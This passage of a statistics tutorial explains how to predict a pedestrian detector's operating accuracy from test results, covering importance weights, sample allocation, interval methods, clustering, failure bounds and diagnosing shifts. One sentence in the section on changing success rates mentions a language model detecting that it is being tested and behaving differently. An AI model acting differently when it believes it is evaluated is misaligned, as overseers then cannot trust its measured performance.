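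The effective sample size of 571 is too high. A random sample of 571 pedestrians from the operating domain would give a standard error of 1.59 points, but the prediction's standard error is 1.77, which a random sample of only 461 would match. The paper on *balance* (2023), a software package for survey weights, explains that the formula for effective sample size assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. That assumption fails for the detector, because its outcomes are least predictable in the most heavily weighted cases. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also warns that leaving out the quantity being averaged can cause substantial error. The effective sample size is useful as a quick warning sign, but the standard error should come from the variance formula.

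Some analysts reduce the variance by *clipping*, or replacing every weight above a cap with the cap. If the developers cap the weights at 2 and divide by the new total weight, the standard error falls from 1.77 to 1.44 points. But the cap also reduces the share of rainy nights in the prediction from 20% to 11%, which raises the predicted accuracy to 85.0%, an upward bias of 2.5 points.

Clipping weights at a higher cap reduces bias, while a lower cap reduces variance, as *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm For Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2025) shows for estimates of averages. Clipping can help when a few cases have weights in the hundreds, but there is less to gain when weights are moderate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested caps of 5, 10 and 50 on datasets with known true values, where no weight exceeded 50, and the median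 change from clipping was zero at every cap. In a safety prediction, clipping also underweights the contexts that are underrepresented in the test set. If those contexts are also the hard ones, the predicted accuracy will be too high.

### Planning the test for a known operating mix

If the developers know the operating mix before they test, they can choose how many photographs to take in each context. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimises the variance for a fixed total number of tests. It makes the number of tests in each context proportional to

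p_O(c) · √(g(c) · [1 − g(c)]).

| Context | Original test | Operating mix | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 600 | 300 | 190 |
| Day, rain | 200 | 200 | 175 |
| Night, clear | 150 | 300 | 349 |
| Night, rain | 50 | 200 | 285 |
| Standard error | 1.77 points | 1.13 points | 1.09 points |

The Neyman column adds up to 999 because of rounding. With the original proportions, the developers would need about 2,660 photographs to reach the same standard error of 1.09 points.

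Most of the improvement comes from matching the operating mix, which requires no knowledge of the success rates. Neyman allocation requires a guess at those rates, and a wrong guess can raise the standard error by more than a right one lowers it. If the developers expected a success rate of 99% on rainy nights, the rule would assign only 75 tests to them, and the standard error would be 1.39 points. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) calls the rule generally infeasible for monitoring deployed classifiers, because estimating the variances would take many labels.

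Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured both effects on language models. They used 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. People had already checked these answers against the evidence the system cited, and an automatic judge had scored them. The researchers grouped the answers by score, then simulated an evaluation with 250 human labels per system, giving more labels to groups whose scores implied uncertain outcomes. The mean squared error was lower than with proportional sampling from the same groups for 13 of the 19 systems. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

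For the system with the largest increase, the judge was overconfident. People accepted only 77% of the system's answers in the highest-scoring group, but the judge rated all of them as almost certain to be accepted, so the rule cut the group's quota from 25 labels to five. For the system with the largest reduction, the five lowest-scoring groups had no variation, so moving their labels elsewhere added no uncertainty.

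Developers can also learn the variances during testing. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that updates its estimate of each group's variance as results arrive and chooses the next tests accordingly. However, *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) points out that the estimated standard deviations are volatile at the start and that a group's quota can drop to zero. If the first five rainy-night tests all succeeded, the measured variance would be zero, so the rule would assign no more tests there and the lucky result would stay in the prediction. Reusing early results can also make intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues learned quotas from a pilot sample and then pooled all the labels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time.

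They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the group means. For the pedestrian detector, this means testing each group in proportion to its share of the operating mix, which makes the standard error only 0.04 points higher than perfect Neyman allocation would.

Developers who have already run the original test can add to it. Another 200 photographs in the same proportions would lower the standard error from 1.77 to 1.62 points, but taking 130 of them on rainy nights and 70 on clear nights would lower it to 1.20.

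### Small counts and uncertain context probabilities

The variance formula fails when a context has few tests. If the detector finds all four pedestrians in four snow photographs, g(c) · [1 − g(c)] is zero, so the context with the weakest evidence adds nothing to the calculated error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on this kind of formula on 80,000 simulated sets of test results, with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the *Wilson interval*, whose width stays above zero even when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%, or a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution.

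The Bayesian version extends easily to a weighted sum, and it can include uncertainty about the context probabilities as well. Suppose these come from 200 pedestrians in the customer's footage, of whom people labelled 60 as clear day, 40 as daytime rain, 60 as clear night and 40 as rainy night. A *Dirichlet distribution* extends the beta distribution to several shares that must add up to 1. The developers can then simulate the prediction:

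1. Draw a set of context probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the four counts plus one, here 61, 41, 61 and 41.
2. Draw a success rate for each context from a beta distribution whose parameters are its successes plus one and its failures plus one. For rainy nights this is Beta(31, 21).
3. Multiply each success rate by its context probability and add up the products.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

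The results average 82.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If only the success rates vary, the standard deviation is 1.74 points, close to the 1.77 from the formula. The footage therefore adds little error, and labelling more of it would reduce the uncertainty less than testing on more rainy nights.

If the context probabilities are instead an expert's guess, a developer who trusts the guess about as much as data from 20 observed pedestrians could represent them with a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 6, 4, 6 and 4. Uncertainty about the context probabilities alone would then give the prediction a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the total standard deviation would be about 3.4 points.

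The Dirichlet distribution suits counts from a random sample. If the probabilities come from weather records, the main uncertainty may be the variation between years, which a large number of recorded hours does not reduce. In step 1, the developers could instead draw a whole year at random from the records.

### Clustered test cases

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 pedestrians as independent. But pedestrians filmed on the same drive share the street, the light and the rain on the lens, so the detector tends to find or miss them together. If m cases come from each drive and the outcomes within a drive have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) · ρ. Suppose the 50 rainy-night pedestrians come from ten drives with five each, and ρ is 0.5. The variance of the rainy-night estimate triples, and the standard error of the prediction rises from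 1.77 to 2.64 points, even if the outcomes in the other contexts are independent.

The correlation is usually unknown, but the developers can calculate the variance without it. They subtract from each outcome s_i the success rate of its context, scale the difference, and add up the results within each drive before squaring:

variance = Σ over drives [ Σ over cases i in the drive (p_O(c_i) / n(c_i)) · (s_i − g(c_i)) ]²

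If every drive supplies one case, this equals the earlier formula. If all cases have equal weight, it is essentially the clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

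Another solution is to resample whole drives at random, with replacement, and recalculate the prediction each time. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents in beach footage, resamples its 71 test videos this way because models tend to succeed or fail on entire videos. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), resampling videos instead of individual trials made the intervals up to 2.12 times wider.

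When all the frames come from one long recording, the developers can resample blocks of consecutive frames. The blocks must be longer than the correlation time between frames. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a paper on reconstructing moving scenes from video, measured a correlation time of about 6 frames in one recording and 47 in another. In the second recording, 1,000 frames carry about as much information as 21 independent ones.

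None of these corrections works well with very few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow for small test sets. If only three of 60 drives include a rainy night, about one resample in twenty has no rainy night, and the others draw their rainy nights from the same three drives. Solving this requires recording more drives.

### Comparing two detectors

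The second detector's predicted accuracy of 86.5% was four points above the first one's. Its developers tested it on 2,000 pedestrians, so its standard error is 1.09 points. The two tests were separate, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.77² + 1.09²) = 2.08 points. The 95% interval for the second detector's lead runs from −0.1 to 8.1 points. The second detector is probably better for this customer, but the tests don't quite rule out that the two are equally accurate.

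Testing both detectors on the same photographs would be more efficient. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two systems on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. If both detectors ran on the original 1,000 photographs and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 within each context, the standard error of the difference would be 1.67 points, compared with 2.08 points using 3,000 photographs.

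### Harmful failures

Reweighting can also predict the task failures and harmful failures that O'Brien and colleagues distinguish. Suppose the developers count a missed pedestrian as a harmful failure if the person stood in the vehicle's path, and as a task failure otherwise.

| Context | p_O(c) | Success | Task failure | Harmful failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 0.30 | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
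| Day, rain | 0.20 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Night, clear | 0.30 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Night, rain | 0.20 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Test set | | 90% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Reweighted | | 82.5% | 12.75% | 4.75% |

The predicted overall failure rate is 1.75 times the rate in the test, but the predicted harmful-failure rate is 2.5 times its test rate, because harmful failures are more concentrated on rainy nights. The harmful-failure rate is also less certain relative to its size. It depends mainly on eight harmful failures in 50 photographs, and its standard error is 1.15 percentage points, about a quarter of the rate.

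A safer detector might have no harmful failures in 1,000 tests, but its true harmful-failure rate in the test domain could still be above zero. If that rate were q, the probability of seeing no harmful failures in 1,000 independent tests would be (1 − q)^1,000. This probability drops below 5% once q exceeds about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%.

The bound doesn't apply to the customer when the operating mix differs from the test mix. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived a replacement for this case in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They studied nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor after any of several kinds of fault. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers simulated 5,000 such events to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000.

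Their method considers every combination of failure rates that would have had at least a 5% chance of producing no failures in the tests. Among these combinations, it finds the one with the highest overall failure rate in operation. The worst combination usually puts all the failures in the context with the fewest tests relative to its operating probability. For the detector, this is rainy nights. A harmful-failure rate of 5.8% there would still have a 5% chance of going unnoticed in 50 tests, and with a fifth of operation on rainy nights, it would give an overall rate of 0.20 × 5.8% = 1.16%. Bishop and Povyakalo also derive a simpler formula, which is always slightly more cautious:

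upper bound = ln(1/α) · max [p_O(c) / n(c)], with the maximum taken over all contexts c

Here α is 1 minus the confidence level, so ln(1/α) is about 3 for 95% confidence. The largest ratio is 0.20 / 50 = 0.004, so the bound is about 1.2%. This is four times the raw bound, because the largest importance weight is 4. We can also think of the test set as shrinking to 250 cases. If we keep all 50 rainy-night photographs and discard others until the set matches the operating mix, the four contexts have 75, 50, 75 and 50 photographs left.

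Dividing 3 by the effective sample size of 571 would give a much smaller bound, 0.52%. Bishop and Povyakalo show that an earlier formula by the engineer Wolfgang Ehrenberger, which is equivalent to this calculation, can give a bound that is far too low. In their example, it gives 0.2% when the correct bound is 4%. The effective sample size describes the typical error of an average, but a zero-failure bound must hold even for the worst possible distribution of failures across contexts.

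The best test plan therefore differs from the one for accuracy. Allocating 1,000 tests in proportion to the operating mix would give a bound of 0.3%, while Neyman allocation would give 0.47% because it assigns so few tests to clear days. The developers could also bring the original test set's bound back to 0.3% by adding 150 photographs taken on clear nights and 150 taken on rainy nights, provided none of them produced a harmful failure.

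Extra tests also make the bound less sensitive to errors in the context probabilities. If rainy nights turned out to be 30% of operation instead of 20%, the bound from the original test would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme case, in which one class of events received 6 of 3,000 tests. If the operating probability of this class were 10 percentage points higher than expected, the simple formula would give a bound 51 times the original. Adding 300 tests of this class reduces the factor to about 2.2.

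If a context has no tests, the bound must allow for every case in it being a harmful failure. If snow were untested and made up 5% of operation, the bound would be about 6%.

Clustering also weakens the bound. If the rainy-night pedestrians come from ten drives, with five in each, and the detector would fail on either all five in a drive or none, the tests are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds for failure-free tests that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

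### Precision, F1 and AUC

The success rate can be averaged across contexts because it is a share of the same cases that the context probabilities describe. Several other common metrics can't be averaged this way. *Precision*, for example, is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, so it also depends on how often the detector raises false alarms where there is no pedestrian.

A detector that examines regions of an image might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of pedestrians, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it raises no alarm in 95% of empty regions. If 10% of regions contain a pedestrian, 9% of all regions produce correct alarms and 4.5% produce false ones, so precision is 9 / 13.5 = 67%. If only 1% contain a pedestrian, the same detector produces correct alarms in 0.9% of regions and false ones in 4.95%, so precision falls to 15%.

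Now suppose half of the regions come from city streets, where 10% contain a pedestrian, and half from highways, where 1% do.

| | City streets | Highways | Average of the two | Correct overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 15% | 41% | 51% |
| F1 | 77% | 26% | 51% | 65% |

*F1* combines precision and sensitivity in one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed pedestrians. For the last column, the developers reweight these counts, add them up over the contexts, and then calculate *F1* from the totals.

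The share of regions with a pedestrian may itself change within a context. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, writes the weight for this situation as a product, which in the notation used here is

weight = [p_O(c) / p_T(c)] · [p_O(y | c) / p_T(y | c)]

where y states whether a pedestrian is present. In a single context where the share of regions with a pedestrian falls from 10% to 1%, regions with a pedestrian get a weight of 0.1 and empty ones a weight of 1.1. Per 1,000 regions, 90 correct alarms then count as 9 and 45 false alarms as 49.5, which gives the precision of 15% again. The stability assumption now applies to sensitivity and specificity within each context.

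*AUC* is the probability that a random region with a pedestrian receives a higher score than a random empty one. The two regions may come from different contexts. Suppose a detector gives pedestrians a score of 0.9 by day and 0.4 at night, and gives empty regions 0.5 by day and 0.1 at night. Within each context it ranks every pair correctly, so both AUCs are 100%. But if day and night are equally common, a quarter of all pairs match a pedestrian at night with an empty region by day, and the detector ranks all of these wrongly. The overall AUC is therefore 75%, whereas any average of the two AUCs would be 100%. Developers therefore need to recalculate the overall AUC from the individual scores, with a weight on each case.

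Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, raise a more basic objection to AUC. They prove that for a detector with well-calibrated scores, AUC amounts to an average of accuracy over many prevalences (shares of positive cases), weighted according to the detector's scores. The weights may therefore differ between two detectors, and neither set reflects the prevalence the customer faces. They propose that users set a lower and an upper limit on prevalence and average performance over that range, spacing the values evenly on a log-odds scale. If the limits are one in 100 and one in 10,000, about half of the weight falls on each side of one in 1,000.

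The variance formula for success rates doesn't apply to these metrics either. The developers can still resample drives or draw the error rates from beta distributions, recalculating the metric from the reweighted counts or scores each time.

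## Checking that success rates hold within each context

In the earlier example, a difference in street lighting changed the success rates within contexts and made the prediction 1.2 points too high. A stronger hidden variable can cause a larger error.

Suppose that on clear nights the detector finds 90% of pedestrians on lit streets and 50% on unlit ones. In the test set, 75% of clear-night pedestrians are on lit streets, so the measured rate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, as before. In the customer's area, only 25% are on lit streets, so the rate is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, which is 20 points lower. Clear nights make up 30% of operation, so the predicted accuracy of 82.5% is 0.30 × 20 = 6 points too high, and the true accuracy is 76.5%. This error occurs even though the developers entered the right context probabilities.

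### Why test data can't confirm the assumption

A second customer might have the same mix of daylight and weather, but with 75% of clear-night pedestrians on lit streets. The developers would enter the same test results and context probabilities for both customers, and so predict 82.5% for both. That prediction is right for the second customer and six points too high for the first. Any formula that uses only these inputs will give both customers the same prediction, and running more tests of the same kind won't change that.

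Unlabelled footage from the operating domain would show the street lamps, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered developers who know the exact distribution of inputs and correct answers in testing, but only the exact distribution of inputs in operation. They proved that these developers can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in operation only if their assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between inputs and correct answers. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

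The classifier of pedestrians and cyclists from the section on context frequencies illustrates this. It labelled 18% of road users as cyclists in testing and 31% in operation. If the appearance of each class stayed the same (label shift), the classifier's accuracy in operation is 85%, as calculated there. The developers could instead assume that each type of guess is as likely to be right as it was in testing, when 77.8% of "cyclist" guesses and 92.7% of "pedestrian" guesses were right. The predicted accuracy would then be 0.31 × 77.8% + 0.69 × 92.7% = 88.1%, which fits the data equally well. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves, and show that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier.

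### The assumption in causal terms

Since the data can't settle the matter, developers need a reason to believe that success rates will carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out what such a reason must contain. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

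P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over all ages z

where y is the outcome, do(x) means that the researchers assign treatment x, and the asterisk marks New York. This is their transport formula. If x stands for running the detector, y for success and z for the context, it is the reweighting formula. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that it looks like routine standardisation, but that this leaves open why age-specific effects should be the same in both cities.

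They answer with a *selection diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Extra nodes represent unspecified differences between the two populations, and each has an arrow to a variable that may work differently in the two places. In the trial, the node for the difference between the cities has an arrow to age but not to the outcome, so the age-specific effects carry over.

For the detector, the corresponding condition is that the place affects success only through the context features. Street lighting breaks this condition if it isn't one of those features, because it depends on the place and affects detection. Adding it to the features restores the condition.

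A feature that only accompanies the real cause can mislead in either direction. In another of their examples, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers' skills differ because they are older, the treatment's effect may differ too. If they are the same age but learned the language earlier, the effect doesn't change, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Image brightness, which O'Brien and colleagues' procedure ranked first, carries a similar risk. If the customer's cameras use longer exposures, night images will be brighter although the streets are just as dark. Reweighting by brightness would then predict an improvement that might not occur.

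Pearl and Bareinboim also consider features that the treatment itself affects. For these features, the weights must describe the new population under the treatment. Distance to the pedestrian could be such a feature, since a vehicle that slows down when the detector is unsure will record pedestrians at different distances than a human-driven vehicle would. Developers who use distance to define contexts shouldn't take its frequencies from human driving.

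Success rates within a context can change for different reasons, which need different remedies. With street lighting, the mix of inputs changes. Each photograph still has the same correct answer, but dark ones are more common, and splitting the context by lighting solves the problem. The correct answer for a given input may also change. For example, the customer might count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian when the test set's labellers didn't. Splitting the context by features of the photographs can't correct for this, because the same photograph now has a different correct answer. Finally, the system itself may behave differently, as when a language model detects that it is being tested.

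### How often success rates change

The best evidence comes from tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), used US census records and traffic data to train models in one place or year and test them in another. They split each drop in accuracy into the parts due to changed inputs and to a changed relation between inputs and answers. Their examples include six natural shifts.

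| Prediction task | Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Changed address within a year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
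| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

In most of the 169 pairs of places or years with a fall of more than eight points, the changed relation was the main cause. Liu and colleagues put the share at 80% in their introduction and 87.2% in their results. These pairs were chosen for their large falls, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often success rates change.

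This is a problem for reweighting, because each combination of input values in these tables is in effect a very fine context. The income task, for example, has nine features. If the relation between features and outcome changes even for people who match on all nine, reweighting by those features can't predict the fall in accuracy.

Missing variables are one likely cause. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the income data, the fall from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference for South Dakota. A missing variable that matters in one place may be irrelevant in another, so developers have to look for missing variables again for every customer.

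The division into two parts is less reliable when some inputs occur in only one of the two places, because nobody can compare how those inputs relate to the answer in both. Liu and colleagues used a method that gives most weight to inputs common in both places. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that where inputs don't overlap, the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined and can't be estimated, and proposes a replacement. The percentages in the table therefore depend partly on how a changed relation is defined.

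*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) states that changed inputs are the more common problem in computer vision, because people label different images consistently. Even if this is true of the detector's images, we can't assume that its success rate is stable within each context. Each context contains thousands of different images, and a change in their mix is enough to change the success rate.

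### The ImageNet replication

A success rate sometimes seems to have changed within a context because the context was measured badly. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-v2, a new test set for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally difficult by matching *selection frequency*, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows the labelled object. The drop therefore looked like a fall in accuracy among images of equal difficulty.

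Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-v2 to noise in the selection frequencies, which came from about ten annotators per image. They explain the effect with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If we flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, the kept coins match the rigged ones on the measured result, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

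The new images came from a pool with lower selection frequencies on average, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to chance for a candidate image than for an original ImageNet image with the same measurement. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching with n annotators produces a mixture of the intended images and the unfiltered pool. With their illustrative parameters, the intended images make up n / (n + 4) of the mixture, which is 71% for 10 annotators and 91% for 40.

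They then measured the frequencies again with 40 annotators per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although in the earlier measurements it had been slightly higher for the new ones. Reweighting the new images by the better measurements reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Accounting for the remaining noise with a statistical model reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. This gap may reflect a real difference between the images, or models too closely adapted to the original test set.

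Developers who find different success rates in the same context should first check how accurately they measured the context. If a feature is noisy, such as estimated rainfall, they can measure it more carefully in some cases and see whether the difference shrinks.

### Three checks, starting with existing data

The easiest check compares success rates in the same context across the cities, months or cameras in the test set. Suppose the 150 clear-night photographs come equally from two cities, and the detector found 66 of 75 pedestrians in the first (88%) and 54 of 75 in the second (72%). The 16-point difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is 2.5. If the true rates were equal, z would be more than 1.96 from zero in either direction about 5% of the time. Lighting could explain the gap if about 95% of the first city's pedestrians and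 55% of the second's were on lit streets.

With many contexts and cities, some differences will appear by chance. Twenty independent comparisons would produce at least one z-score beyond ±1.96 in 64% of cases even if there were no real differences.

If success rates within a context differ between cities, the contexts are missing something that affects accuracy. Developers can then split the contexts by factors that might explain the difference. For example, if the system finds the pedestrian in 101 of 112 clear-night photographs of lit streets and 19 of 38 of unlit streets, its success rates are 90% and 50%. If the developers learn that 25% of the customer's clear-night pedestrians are on lit streets, they can correct the predicted overall accuracy to 76.5%. The standard error rises from 1.77 to 2.4 percentage points because the prediction now depends heavily on the 38 photographs of unlit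 streets. If they can't find out the share, they still know that the clear-night rate is between about 50% and 90%, which puts overall accuracy between 73.5% and 85.5%.

Neither check can detect a factor that never varied in testing. For that, the developers need labelled cases from the operating domain. People, not the detector, must find the pedestrians in the footage. The developers then compare the observed accuracy with the prediction, allowing for sampling error in both:

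z = (predicted − observed) / √(variance of prediction + variance of observed accuracy)

With 200 labelled pedestrians and a true accuracy of 76.5%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 3.0 points. The predicted accuracy has a standard error of 1.77 points, so a six-point gap between them gives z = 6 / √(3.0² + 1.77²) ≈ 1.7. With 600 labelled pedestrians, the same gap gives z ≈ 2.4.

These are averages, and individual results will vary by chance. The test would detect the six-point gap only about 40% of the time with 200 labels and about 67% of the time with 600. Reaching 80% would take about 1,230 labels. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is therefore poor evidence of stability. It is better to report the confidence interval, which with 200 labels extends nearly seven points on either side of the observed gap.

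Labelling the same number of cases in every context can be more efficient. If 50 of the 200 labels were from clear nights, a fall in that context from 80% to 60% would give an average z of 2.6. The developers should require a z of about 2.5 when they compare four contexts, and the result would exceed this stricter threshold a little over half the time. But if every context had lost six points, a random sample of all pedestrians would be the better choice, because the fall would not be concentrated in any one context.

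Some methods search for the cases where performance changed most. Liu and colleagues train one model on data from each place and use a decision tree to describe the inputs on which the two models disagree. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, the tree identified people with college degrees in fields such as management and education, which led them to consider English proficiency. Adding 250 labelled cases from that group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether performance fell sharply in any subgroup, after experts specify how large the subgroup and the fall must be to matter.

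Statistical tests for a changed relation can also miss real differences. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes a test that detected when 10% of the labels on a set of small photographs were corrupted (z = 3.3), but the differences between groups of human annotators on the same photographs were too small for it to detect.

### Dividing a fall between the mix and the rates

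Once the developers have labelled operating data, they can work out why accuracy fell from 90% in testing to 76.5% in operation. Changing the context frequencies first, while keeping the success rates measured in testing, lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. Changing the clear-night success rate from 80% to 60% then lowers it by another 6 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* uses the same order for its overall division of the performance drop.

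The size of each effect depends on which change is applied first. If the clear-night rate changes first, while clear nights are still only 15% of cases, accuracy falls by 3 points. The new mix then lowers it by another 10.5 points.

| | Due to the mix | Due to the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Rates change first | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Average | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The two orders differ by 3 points because clear nights became both more common and harder, and this joint effect is counted with whichever change comes second. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition in 1955 that in effect averages the two orders. The first row is more useful for checking a reweighted prediction, because 7.5 points is the change the developers predicted and 6 points is their error.

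Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend the average to any number of causes. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of all the variables. Each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, is a *mechanism* that may differ between the two domains.
2. For every combination of mechanisms, calculate the performance if only those had changed. This uses importance weights, which come from classifiers trained to distinguish cases from the two domains.
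3. For each mechanism, record how much performance changes when it joins a combination of the others.
4. Average these changes over all the orders in which the mechanisms could join. The result is the mechanism's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, and the values add up to the total change.

With only two mechanisms, this attributes 9.0 points to the context mix and 4.5 to the success rates. If the graph also includes street lighting, it attributes the 4.5 points to lighting instead, because the detector performs as before on both lit and unlit streets. Whether the success rates count as having changed therefore depends on which variables the developers include.

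Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph is known and that every variable in it is observed. They note that data alone can't generally establish the direction of the arrows, so the graph has to come from experts. The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism, so they use approximations when there are many mechanisms.

In one experiment, a model was trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the American Midwest, with some older patients deliberately left out of the data, and then tested on patients in the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the fall in performance by 36.6%. For a model that recognises tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the fall in accuracy to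 changes in the images, and less to changes in how the images relate to diagnoses.

A simpler method, used for credit scoring in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), tests in turn whether changes in the mix of borrowers and in the inputs explain a fall in performance, then attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself. This is correct only if the tests include every relevant variable. Applied to the pedestrian detector without lighting data, the method would attribute to the detector a six-point drop that comes from darker streets.

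### The system's confidence as a second opinion

Many classifiers output a confidence score with each answer, and developers can collect these scores in operation without labels. The scores may fall if the customer's cases are harder in ways that the context features don't capture.

Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence*, a method that turns the scores into an accuracy estimate. The classifier of pedestrians and cyclists was wrong on 10% of its test cases. The developers find the threshold that 10% of the test scores fall below, then find the share of scores from operation that fall below it. If that share is 16%, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The method suits classifiers better than detectors, because a detector may produce no score for a pedestrian it misses.

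On new versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-v2, estimates from one variant of the threshold method were off by 0.8 points on average. The error was 6.5 points for reweighting that used only the classifier's confidence as a context feature. Confidence is a much weaker choice than features selected for the task. The same variant of the threshold method did worse when the operating data contained new kinds of object within familiar classes, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points on four such datasets.

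*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) combines confidence with importance weights. Its method, PAPE, is for models that choose between two classes from tabular data. PAPE first trains a classifier to distinguish operating inputs from test inputs, and uses it to calculate a weight for each test case. It then learns from the weighted test cases how likely the positive class is at each model score. PAPE uses this relationship to convert each operating score into the probability that the model's answer is right. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. If the probabilities for four answers are 95%, 90%, 75% and 60%, the estimate is 80%.

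Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on 959 combinations of dataset and model, using US census data, and report that it outperformed the alternatives. They left out the MANDOLINE framework because it requires users to describe the shift. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, a company that monitors deployed models, so an independent comparison would be useful.

PAPE assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. It can still correct for some changes that coarse contexts hide, because it weights individual cases. If a table recorded street lighting, for instance, PAPE would give more weight to cases from unlit streets even if nobody had named lighting as a context feature. But if the customer defines pedestrians differently, PAPE and reweighting will both be wrong, possibly by the same amount.

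A large gap between a reweighted prediction and a confidence-based estimate is a good reason to label operating data. Agreement between them is less informative, because a classifier can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

### How large a fall would change the decision

If the developers can't label any operating data, they can still calculate how much a given fall in the success rates would matter. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. If the rate in context c is d(c) lower in operation than in testing, the accuracy is

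Σ p_O(c) · [g(c) − d(c)], summed over all contexts c.

| Assumed fall | Accuracy in operation |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| 10 points on clear nights | 79.5% |
| 10 points on all nights | 77.5% |
| 10 points in every context | 72.5% |

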